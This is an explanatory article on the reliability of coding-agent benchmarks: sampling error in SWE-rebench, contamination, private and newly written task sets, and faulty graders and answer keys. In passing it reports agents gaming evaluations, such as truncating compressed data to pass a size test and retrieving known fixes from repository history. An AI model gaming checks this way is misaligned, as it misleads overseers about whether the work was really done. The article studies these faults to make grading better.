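Claude Opus 4.6's score appears to have risen from 51.7% on 48 tasks from January 2026 to 65.3% on 57 tasks from February. The February score comes from the official leaderboard and the January score from AI-Radar (2026). The official notes for January rank the model first but don't give its score. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists 52.9% for January, which matches AI-Radar's figure for the same model in Claude Code. AI-Radar and Wizwand both match the official notes on Kimi K2.5, at 37.9%, so 51.7% is probably right.

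The model itself was the same in both months. What changed was the tasks and the scaffold. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of everything that the benchmark might have included, the choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of at most:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is up to 7.2 points for January and 6.3 for February, which makes the standard error of the difference between the months up to 9.6 points. A rise of 13.6 points could therefore come from the February tasks happening to be easier.

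These figures are upper limits, which a model reaches if it solves each task in every run or in none. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that in February, when it solved 34 tasks in all five runs, 17 in none and six in only some. This lowers the February figure only slightly, to about six points.

The leaderboard's published error for that score is 0.66 points, about a tenth as large. The team calculates it from the five runs:

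run-to-run error = s / √5

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. Every run uses the same 57 tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy, all five scores are too high by a similar amount and s stays small. The published error measures how much the average might change if the team tested the model again on the same tasks. It doesn't measure how much the score might change on next month's tasks, which most readers would want to know. More runs would shrink the published error without making the tasks more representative.

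The scaffold also changed in February. The team removed the worked example from the prompt and the limit of 80 steps. For some tasks, it also began telling agents the names and inputs of functions that the hidden tests call, so that a correct solution would no longer fail because of a wrong guess. Other models' scores rose as well:

| System | January | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
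| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

Every system improved, which could be because the tasks were easier or because the scaffold changed. Claude Code uses its own scaffold, so the new prompt and step limit didn't affect it, and it improved much less than the same model did in the SWE-rebench scaffold. This suggests the scaffold changes contributed several points, though with so few tasks this too could be chance.

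Comparing models within one month is safer because they all face the same tasks. But in a batch of 57, a single task is worth 1.75 points. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by the equivalent of half a task, and the top 13 entries were within four tasks of one another. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points, and the team noted that it "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5. In February, Kimi K2.5 was ahead by 1.1 points.

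Small batches also make it hard to measure how far scores on fresh issues fall below scores on frozen ones. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% on the frozen SWE-bench Verified set. Its score on fresh issues was 26.5 points lower in January and 12.9 points lower in February.

The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes an update with 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May. For a model that scores 60%, that reduces the error from task choice to at most 4.7 points. Reducing it to two points would take 600 tasks, or about a year of batches the size of February's, and by then the oldest tasks would no longer be fresh for new models. SWE-rebench lets readers choose the range of dates, so they can use a longer range for a more precise score or a recent one for fresher tasks.

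### How fresh tasks age

Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* warns that Claude 4.5 may have seen some of the benchmark's solutions, because the model's knowledge extends to July 2025. The 300-task Lite subset contains only issues from October 2024 to March 2025. Microsoft adds 50 Python tasks a month to the main test set but keeps the Lite and Verified subsets frozen to keep leaderboard scores comparable and testing affordable. A recent score on either subset is therefore as suspect as one on any other frozen set.

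Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, released 860 tasks from the leaderboard with ready-made containers. This lets other people check the team's results, but it also makes the tasks easy to train on. Complete records of agents' runs are public too, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* draws on those of one agent on 6,271 SWE-rebench tasks. Training on the successful runs would expose a model to each fix and every step that led to it.

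Using new issues doesn't stop developers from training models on the same type of task. SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks are largely meant for such training, and Li and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5 used RepoLaunch to make training tasks. GLM-5 then tied for third on SWE-rebench in February, and part of its score may come from that training.

Users have told Microsoft that some task environments also stop working over time, so that even the gold patch fails. Microsoft recommends running the gold patch three times before a test and leaving out any task on which it fails, and it allows testers to calculate scores from the remaining tasks only. This is fairer to the agent, but two teams that test in different months may report scores on different sets of tasks.

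SWE-rebench also regularly retires older models to save effort, so Claude Opus 4.5, which led the leaderboard in late 2025, has no result for February 2026. Without results from older models on each new batch of tasks, nobody can tell whether a higher top score means better agents or easier tasks. Retesting a few older models every month would help, and they would be the least likely to have seen the new tasks.

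## Tasks kept private or newly written

Fresh issues protect a benchmark from contamination only until the next models train on them. Benchmark makers can also keep tasks secret or write new ones whose solutions have never been public. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, relies on secrecy and software licences. ExpertCrowd-SWE, from the freelance network Toptal, uses both new tasks and secrecy.

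### How Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories and divided them into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Where the code comes from | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scores only |
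| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects with copyleft licences | Neither |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the legal risk to keep AI developers from training commercial models on such code. Most of the projects in the original SWE-bench have permissive licences, which do not require this.

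The licence is a weak barrier because it works only if developers choose to filter their data. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* calls it a "legal deterrent". Some developers do filter. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports checking that none of the repositories in the company's training tasks appear in SWE-Bench Pro. But when Anthropic searched its models' patches for signs of memorisation, it flagged at least 8% of tasks in Pro, so some of this code has probably reached training data. The held-out part has the same weakness, because its code and fixes are on GitHub even though its task list is secret. Only the commercial part uses private code.

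Deng and colleagues built tasks from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) rather than from issues. The older commit is the agent's starting point, and the newer one supplies the gold patch and the tests. They left out small fixes, so the average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files. They also capped each repository at 100 tasks, which prevents one project from dominating as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

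Commit messages rarely explain a problem fully, so people wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. Where the tests call new functions, the agent also gets their names. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a backup source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Under the requirements, the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several matches for one book number. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop largely to tests rejecting valid solutions that took a different form. SWE-Bench Pro therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification, which few real bug reports provide.

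### Scores on public and private code

In the first results, every model scored lower on the startups' commercial code than on the public tasks. The public scores here come from runs capped at 50 turns and $2 per task, the runs Scale AI compares with the commercial scores.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | −8.4 |
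| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

With 276 commercial tasks, the gap between public and commercial scores is more than three times its standard error for GPT-5 at high effort, but could be due to chance for Claude Opus 4.1. Deng and colleagues also report a public score of 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing that with the best commercial score, 17.8%, would greatly exaggerate the gap, because the 43.6% comes from runs with looser limits.

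Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), treats the drop in scores from the public tasks to the commercial ones as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Models' exposure to the public code could explain some of the drop. The startups' code may also be harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the result. The commercial tasks differ from the public ones in both respects, so comparing the scores can't show how much each contributed.

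Comparing the public part with the held-out part would be more informative, because both come from the same kind of project and went through the same process. If a model did much better on the public part, the most likely reason would be that it had trained on the released tasks. Deng and colleagues set the held-out part aside for this purpose, but Scale Labs does not plan to put results from the held-out part on the public leaderboards.

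For later models the gap varies widely. According to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on public code and 23.4% on commercial code, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1% on commercial code, only 4.8 points below its public score. The two models ran in different scaffolds on the public part, so the test conditions may explain the contrast as much as the models do. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the top scorer on both parts in September 2026, with 61.5% on public code and 51.5% on commercial code.

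### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure comes from the capped runs with GPT-5, and the second is the score Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 using its own scaffold. Looser limits account for part of the increase. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% with the caps and 41.8% without them.

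The scaffold contributed too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested GPT-5.4 on the public part and measured 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% in Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Even after these adjustments, there is a large improvement that must come from better models. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* shows Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the full set of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the corrected version of the benchmark, and 98.0% on the hard subset.

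By then OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of the original, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. It had also called for benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE: requests written for the test

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has 100 change requests covering 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Engineers who knew the projects wrote each request, along with a solution and a grader. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

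Task authors may not use a bug that somebody has already fixed in public, or any code that belongs to an employer or client. They may start from an open issue, but they must write the solution themselves, without AI. A reviewer approves a draft of the request and the grading plan before the author builds anything. Thirty-nine engineers worked on tasks, and the final 100 came from 17 of them.

Most tasks use versions of the projects from August or September 2026. The agent works offline and cannot read the project's later history. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. The projects are public, though, and Vrdoljak and colleagues accept that models have probably trained on the projects' code. Models may be familiar with these repositories even if they have never seen the requested changes.

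The grader gives partial credit. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and a score cᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1:

- If the run fails a gate, its score is 0.
- If it passes the gates but fails a blocker, its score is the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and a cap, such as 0.60.
- Otherwise, its score is Σ wᵢcᵢ.

A gate is a condition the agent must meet however good the rest of its work is, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. A blocker is an essential property of the change, and failing one caps the score. An agent that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 scores 0.60. Gates and blockers lowered the score of about one run in ten. Almost all criteria are programs that check behaviour, and judgements by language models make up less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

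Before a task enters the benchmark, its grader must give full marks to the author's solution and zero to both the unchanged code and a patch that adds only a comment. Some tasks have further trial patches. On 30 tasks, the grader must fail patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests or recognising the exact inputs the grader uses. On 42, it must give low scores to lazy attempts, and on 35, it must accept a valid solution that differs from the author's. These safeguards are better than those behind SWE-bench's inherited tests, but for the other 65 tasks nobody has shown in this way that the grader accepts a second correct solution.

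Each of the seven models attempted every task five times, in October 2026:

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
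| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance, and the two succeed on different tasks. On 14 of the 100 tasks, their scores differ by at least 40 points. GPT-6 Astra is more consistent and takes about a fifth as many steps, while Claude Opus 5.5 solves more tasks at least once.

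Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output. This happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5, 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and never with GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks in those 27 runs were typical, counting the runs as zeros would have lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about three points, which is most of its lead. Users also have to pay for attempts in which the agent runs out of steps.

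Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks to be hard for current models, so the low scores show how agents compare on difficult requests, not how often they would succeed with ordinary ones. Selecting hard tasks does help to separate the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, but the same four models are spread over 35 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

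### Benchmarks that stay inside companies

A company can keep all its tasks private by testing models itself. OpenAI did this with Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark unrelated to Toptal's. As Ganhotra reports, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. The result may fairly measure progress between the two OpenAI models, but a buyer can't use it to compare OpenAI with a competitor.

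An outside tester can also license private code from several companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from such code, including work on billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. The best of eight combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Specific Labs scored 640 runs, eight per task for each combination. But with only ten tasks, the choice of tasks alone could give the top score a standard error of up to 15 points.

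### Secrecy, new writing and freshness compared

| | Kept private | Newly written | Fresh issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from exposure | Strong if the code is private too, weaker if only the task list is secret | Strong for the solution, but models may know the project | Strong for models trained before the fix |
| Can outsiders check the tasks? | No, apart from any released sample | Yes, if the makers publish them | Yes |
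| Cost per task | Low for public code, higher for code that testers must buy or license | Highest, often days of expert work | Lowest, since software does most of the work |
| How long it lasts | Until the tasks leak | Until publication, or until the project makes the same change | Until the next models' training data includes the fix |

Writing tasks by hand takes far more work than generating them automatically. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of that benchmark's tasks. The automated pipeline in *SWE-rebench V2* produced more than 36,000 tasks. At 40 hours each, people would need more than 1.4 million hours to write that many. Writing new tasks by hand is therefore practical for a test of a hundred tasks, but not for frequent large batches.

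Writing new tasks also gives little lasting protection by itself, because models can train on the tasks once they are released, so makers often withhold some of them. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. Snorkel AI made 50 Senior SWE-Bench tasks public and kept 50 private, although those tasks come from real pull requests.

### Can anyone trust a test they can't see?

Users of a private benchmark have to trust its makers that the tasks are fair, and SWE-Bench Pro gives them good reason for caution. OpenAI found the faults in the public part only because it could read the tasks. The commercial and held-out parts came from a similar process, so they probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't count them. CAIS found that agents working on the public part could look up the fix in the project's saved history or download it from GitHub. It closed both routes and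 published the repaired version, which nobody outside Scale AI could have done for a private set.

Testing a hosted model also reveals private tasks to its provider, which receives the request and all the code that the agent reads. The companies that served the seven models in the ExpertCrowd-SWE test have therefore received all 76 withheld requests.

When a tester runs private tasks on a provider's model, the provider sees the model's attempts but not the gold patches or graders, so it doesn't learn which attempts passed. This leak is less serious than publication, but it is still harmful because a strong model's attempts will include many correct solutions, and the provider could have engineers or another model work out the rest. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping the data or training on it, though the tester would have trouble proving a breach.

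Testers can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines, as Deng and colleagues did. For other models, Scale Labs has a rule that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. If Scale Labs applied this rule strictly, each company could enter a given test only once, and nobody could use the test to track progress. The commercial leaderboard lists both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so Scale Labs seems to apply the rule more loosely.

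Publishing a sample partly answers the complaint about trust. Outsiders can check ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 released tasks for unclear requests and unfair graders, then judge how likely the other 76 are to have the same faults. This works only if the sample is typical, and the makers could support that by reporting separate scores for the released and private tasks. If the gap between those scores widened after release, that would also suggest contamination.

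Ganhotra wants internal benchmarks to meet the same standard as public ones, with their makers disclosing how they reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests impose and how they checked for leaks. The makers could do this without revealing the tasks. Readers would still have to trust them unless an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, examined the tasks and published the error rate.

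## When the grading is wrong

Outsiders can check the tasks of a public benchmark, and they have found many that grade agents wrongly. A false failure is a correct solution that the grader rejects, and a false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that it accepts. If S is an agent's score, w the share of its passes that are false and v the share of its failures that are false, then:

true success rate = S × (1 − w) + (1 − S) × v

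Suppose an agent scores 80%, but 10% of its passes and 40% of its failures are graded wrongly. These errors cancel out, so its true success rate is also 80%, even though the grader misjudged 16% of its runs. Grading can therefore be poor even when the overall score is plausible.

### Correct patches that fail

SWE-bench's tests come from developers who were checking one particular change, as OpenAI points out, not defining what every acceptable solution must do.

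The hidden tests for the task `pylint-4551` can reject a correct solution. The issue is a request for Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read Python's type hints. The developer's solution included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent gives the function another name, the import fails and Python can't load the test file. None of the tests in that file run, and the grader counts each missing test as a failure, even if the agent's code produces correct diagrams.

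In `sympy-18199`, the tests cover more than the issue does. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue describes one bug, which is that the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request fixed this and two other reported bugs, and its tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

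OpenAI first called tests like Pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide". It later renamed the second group "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the issue description instead of the tests. A maintainer could fix the mismatch either by deleting the extra SymPy tests or by adding the two missing problems to the issue.

Some tests require exact wording. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes `django-15869`, which asks for a warning when a programmer uses an outdated feature called `length_is`. The tests accept only the developer's exact warning message, which the task description doesn't give.

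A few tests are wrong. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's "is not one of" operator should return true if a value is missing from a list. The developers had mistakenly made it behave like "is one of", and the tests contain the same mistake. They expect "false" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an agent that follows the description fails.

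### Wrong patches that pass

The same post describes the opposite fault in a task from NodeBB, which makes forum software. The requested feature should let new users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. An agent could pass without implementing the feature.

Lenient tests also reward cheating. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepSWE task whose tests check that one compressed file is smaller than another. One agent's code cut the end off the compressed data, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". This made the file smaller but impossible to decompress.

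Other cases are harder to judge. In `django-10973`, the issue asks for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, because the new method accepts only text. The tests use only a text password, so patches from 25 agents passed without the conversion, though they would crash on a password stored as a number. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts these patches as wrong. But if the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, testing for them is similar to enforcing the unstated requirements that cause false failures.

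A project's maintainers can also reject a patch that does everything the issue asks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines this problem.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in July:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
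| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, with a second team checking any fault they reported | AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, and separately five engineers per task |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
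| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were faulty: 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide and seven had other faults. This rate applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The tasks had already passed the screening in 2024.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in Verified. The tests for those tasks can't be rejecting most correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently, but some may be too lenient.

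The audit of Pro probably undercounts lenient tests for a similar reason. The filter looked at model attempts and traces of failed runs, and a lenient test produces few failures to investigate. The agents and researcher named lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. A random sample is better for finding such faults, although OpenAI's engineers are probably more reliable judges than one model.

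The engineers formed an opinion of each Pro task before they saw the filter's analysis, which reduced its influence on them. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. The AI agents could run the code and explore the repository, and they called fewer tasks broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of Pro tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it.

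### Counting the passes again

Several teams have written stronger tests and used them to recheck patches that had already passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests. These strengthened the grading of only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and lowered the leading agents' scores by 0.7 points on average.

The later SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests for 251 tasks. For each fix, the researchers first identified related code that the existing tests never ran, and had a language model write tests for it. Then a model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the tests written so far, and the researchers added tests to catch them. They also loosened any new test that rejected a patch if at least two of three models judged that patch equivalent to the gold patch.

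The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

*TestJack* tailors its tests to each patch instead. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. Each test must pass on the gold patch and fail on the patch being graded. A second AI agent then rejects any test that checks something the description doesn't require.

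| Benchmark | Original score | Score after the recount | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 52.9% | 18.2% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 16.5% | 53.6% |

Writing new tests by hand is not enough to prevent false passes. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon had the highest rates of them, although their makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Their tasks are also much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, which leaves more requirements for an agent to miss and for the tests to overlook. SWE-Marathon's rate is a rough estimate from 28 passing runs on two tasks.

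Pro's high rate may have a separate cause in its task descriptions. The LessWrong post found that they often require details that no test checks. An agent that ignores such a detail passes the original tests but fails the recount.

The two recounts of Verified disagree, at 19.8% and 7.6%. *TestJack* used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than those in *SWE-ABS*. The two papers also used different standards. The SWE-ABS tests take their expected results from the gold patch, while *TestJack* counts only violations of the task description. When *TestJack* applied the SWE-ABS method to the other three benchmarks, a patch-by-patch audit confirmed only about half of the resulting rejections.

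There may be no definitive count of incorrect patches. *TestJack* cites an earlier study, PatchDiff, which reviewed patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. It could confirm only 28.6% of them as incorrect, and most of the rest were impossible to judge.

*TestJack* also assumes that the original tests never require more than the description does, but those for `pylint-4551` do. It rechecks only passes, so its corrected scores can only go down. A full correction would also count false failures as passes. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Verified, the false passes and false failures would cancel out if about 31% of its failures were false.

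For the best models, false passes now matter more than false failures. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% on Verified, so correcting false failures could add at most three points. If 7.6% of its passes are false, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, correcting those (about 37) would lower its score by more than seven points.

### Whether better tests change the ranking

The stronger SWE-ABS tests moved the top agent on SWE-bench Verified to fifth place. The *SWE-ABS* conference slides report that all 30 agents changed rank and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. Yu and colleagues treat the changes as evidence that the original ranking was unreliable.

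Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested whether the new order is any better. They applied the SWE-ABS verdicts to the top 30 agents as of September 2026. Eighteen pairs of neighbouring agents originally had different scores, and the correction reversed the order of eight. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. Almost any change of this size disturbs the order of neighbouring agents, so a reshuffled leaderboard doesn't show that the new tests have found the true order.

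The correction did help separate the best agents from the rest. On the original scores, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and after the correction only five were. The share of false passes also varied between agents, from 10.8% to 23.2%. That variation was more than chance would produce, and larger than most of the gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting groups of equally good agents instead of individual ranks.

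### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

A mistake in a τ-bench answer key can fail every agent that does the right thing. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 faulty airline tasks and keeps the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks have keys with the wrong passenger details. Others have keys that require actions the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that isn't eligible for cancellation. Still others have ambiguous instructions, or request actions that are impossible because the dates have already passed.

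The highest score on the clean tasks is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on Princeton HAL's list for all 50 tasks. If the same agent achieved both scores, it passed only about 32% of its attempts at the faulty tasks. A pass on a faulty task may also be false, because when the answer key breaks the policy, an agent has to break the policy to match it.

The grader can also pass an agent that does nothing. If the correct response to a request is a refusal, the database should stay unchanged. An agent that never calls a tool will therefore pass, even if it only greets the customer, unless the answer key also lists a fact that the agent must tell the customer. It will pass every time, so its pass^k on such tasks is perfect. Testers can easily show the size of this problem by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score beside the others.

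According to Sierra, τ³-bench corrected wrong expected actions and removed ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which reduces false failures. It also tightened the grading criteria, which should reduce false passes.

These faults also occur in other agent benchmarks. Dong and colleagues cite an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. They also cite one that judged that about one in six failed runs on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had been wrongly marked as failures.

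### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If 82 of Verified's 500 tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 83.6%. Vals AI's leaderboard has 17 entries above that level, the highest at 97.0%.

OpenAI's audit of Pro counts some tasks with lenient tests as broken, but these are easier to pass, so they shouldn't lower the limit on scores. Excluding them leaves about 170 broken tasks by the agents' count or 180 by the engineers', which implies a limit of 76.7% or 75.4%. The top score is 80.3%, so the agent passed at least 26 to 36 broken tasks that it should have failed. Of the 50 airline tasks, 26 are sound, which implies a limit of 52%, but the top score is 58.8%.

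Part of the explanation is how OpenAI chose the tasks. It audited the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 did not solve consistently, including those it solved in some of its 64 runs. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a task that is difficult but possible does not lower the maximum score.

Agents can also guess what the tests require. A programmer who knows a project's habits can often predict the name of a new function, and `get_annotation` is a natural name for one that reads type annotations. A thorough agent might also notice the other two faults in SymPy's function and fix them without being asked. Better models should be better at both, so some of these passes reflect skill.

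Guessing is a less convincing explanation for arbitrary details, such as the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from a later release. Memory probably explains some of the passes above the limit, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them.

Lenient tests can't explain the scores on SWE-bench Verified. They make some tasks easier to pass, but they don't help an agent with tasks whose tests require a name that the task description doesn't give.

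Test conditions also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on Verified in Vals AI's runs but only 80.5% in *TestJack*'s, both with mini-SWE-agent. The model's training was the same in both, so exposure to the tasks can't fully explain the gap. *TestJack* used medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered the score. Differences in the test environment could also have contributed, such as repaired tests or access to the solution like some agents had on Pro.

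The auditors may also have been too strict. Engineers who compare a short issue with the tests and the gold patch will easily notice what the issue leaves out, but they may not notice that the surrounding code supplies it. OpenAI's agents, which could examine that code, flagged fewer Pro tasks as broken than the engineers did.

Auditor strictness and good guesses probably explain much of the excess, because Claude Opus 5 passes at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks in Verified and is unlikely to have memorised a hidden detail for every one. Researchers could check this with new tasks whose tests require names that the task description doesn't give. A model can't have memorised those names, so its success rate would show how often guessing alone works.

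### Fresh tasks inherit the same faults

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench also take their tests from pull requests, so using new issues doesn't make the tests fairer. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for new names that the gold patch and the hidden tests share, such as a function that the patch defines and the tests call. It found them in 9 of 26 tasks from SWE-rebench and 66 of 131 from SWE-Bench Pro. These shares are too high to apply to the full benchmarks, because the researchers selected tasks whose solutions introduced new names, and an issue may mention some of the names. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a manual check of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which 10% lacked information that an agent needed.

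Tests that require a name the task never states may lower scores more on a fresh benchmark than on an old one. A model may remember the name from an old task, but on a fresh task it has to guess, so it will fail more often even if it is equally good at programming. Some of the gap between scores on old and fresh tasks could therefore come from unfair tests, which models could pass on the old tasks by remembering the names.

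*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites a cost of about $100 per task for human review, which would come to $2.1 million for the 21,336 tasks in the first SWE-rebench collection. The paper proposes an automatic labeller, ExLabel, that draws lessons from past human decisions, such as "tests should not require details that the issue leaves out", and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. In the paper's experiments, ExLabel wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear descriptions and 15.1% of adequate tests. A model trained on SWE-rebench tasks that passed this filter resolved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a 21.7% improvement over training on unfiltered tasks.

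### Repairing tasks without giving away the answer

The simplest remedy for an unstated name is to state it, as SWE-rebench began to do for some tasks in February 2026. The hard part is deciding how much else to reveal. For a task in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* gives the agent only the new function's name, the file it belongs in and the inputs it takes. A fuller hint, in the style of SWE-Bench Pro, is 13 times as long and also gives the command to run, the preferred settings and the error to raise, which is much of the solution.

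Short hints seem to be enough for at least one model. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 69.5% of 131 Pro tasks when given an average of 1.2 names per task, and between 70.2% and 72.5% when given broader selections, the largest of which averaged 17.2 names. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the difference may be due to chance.

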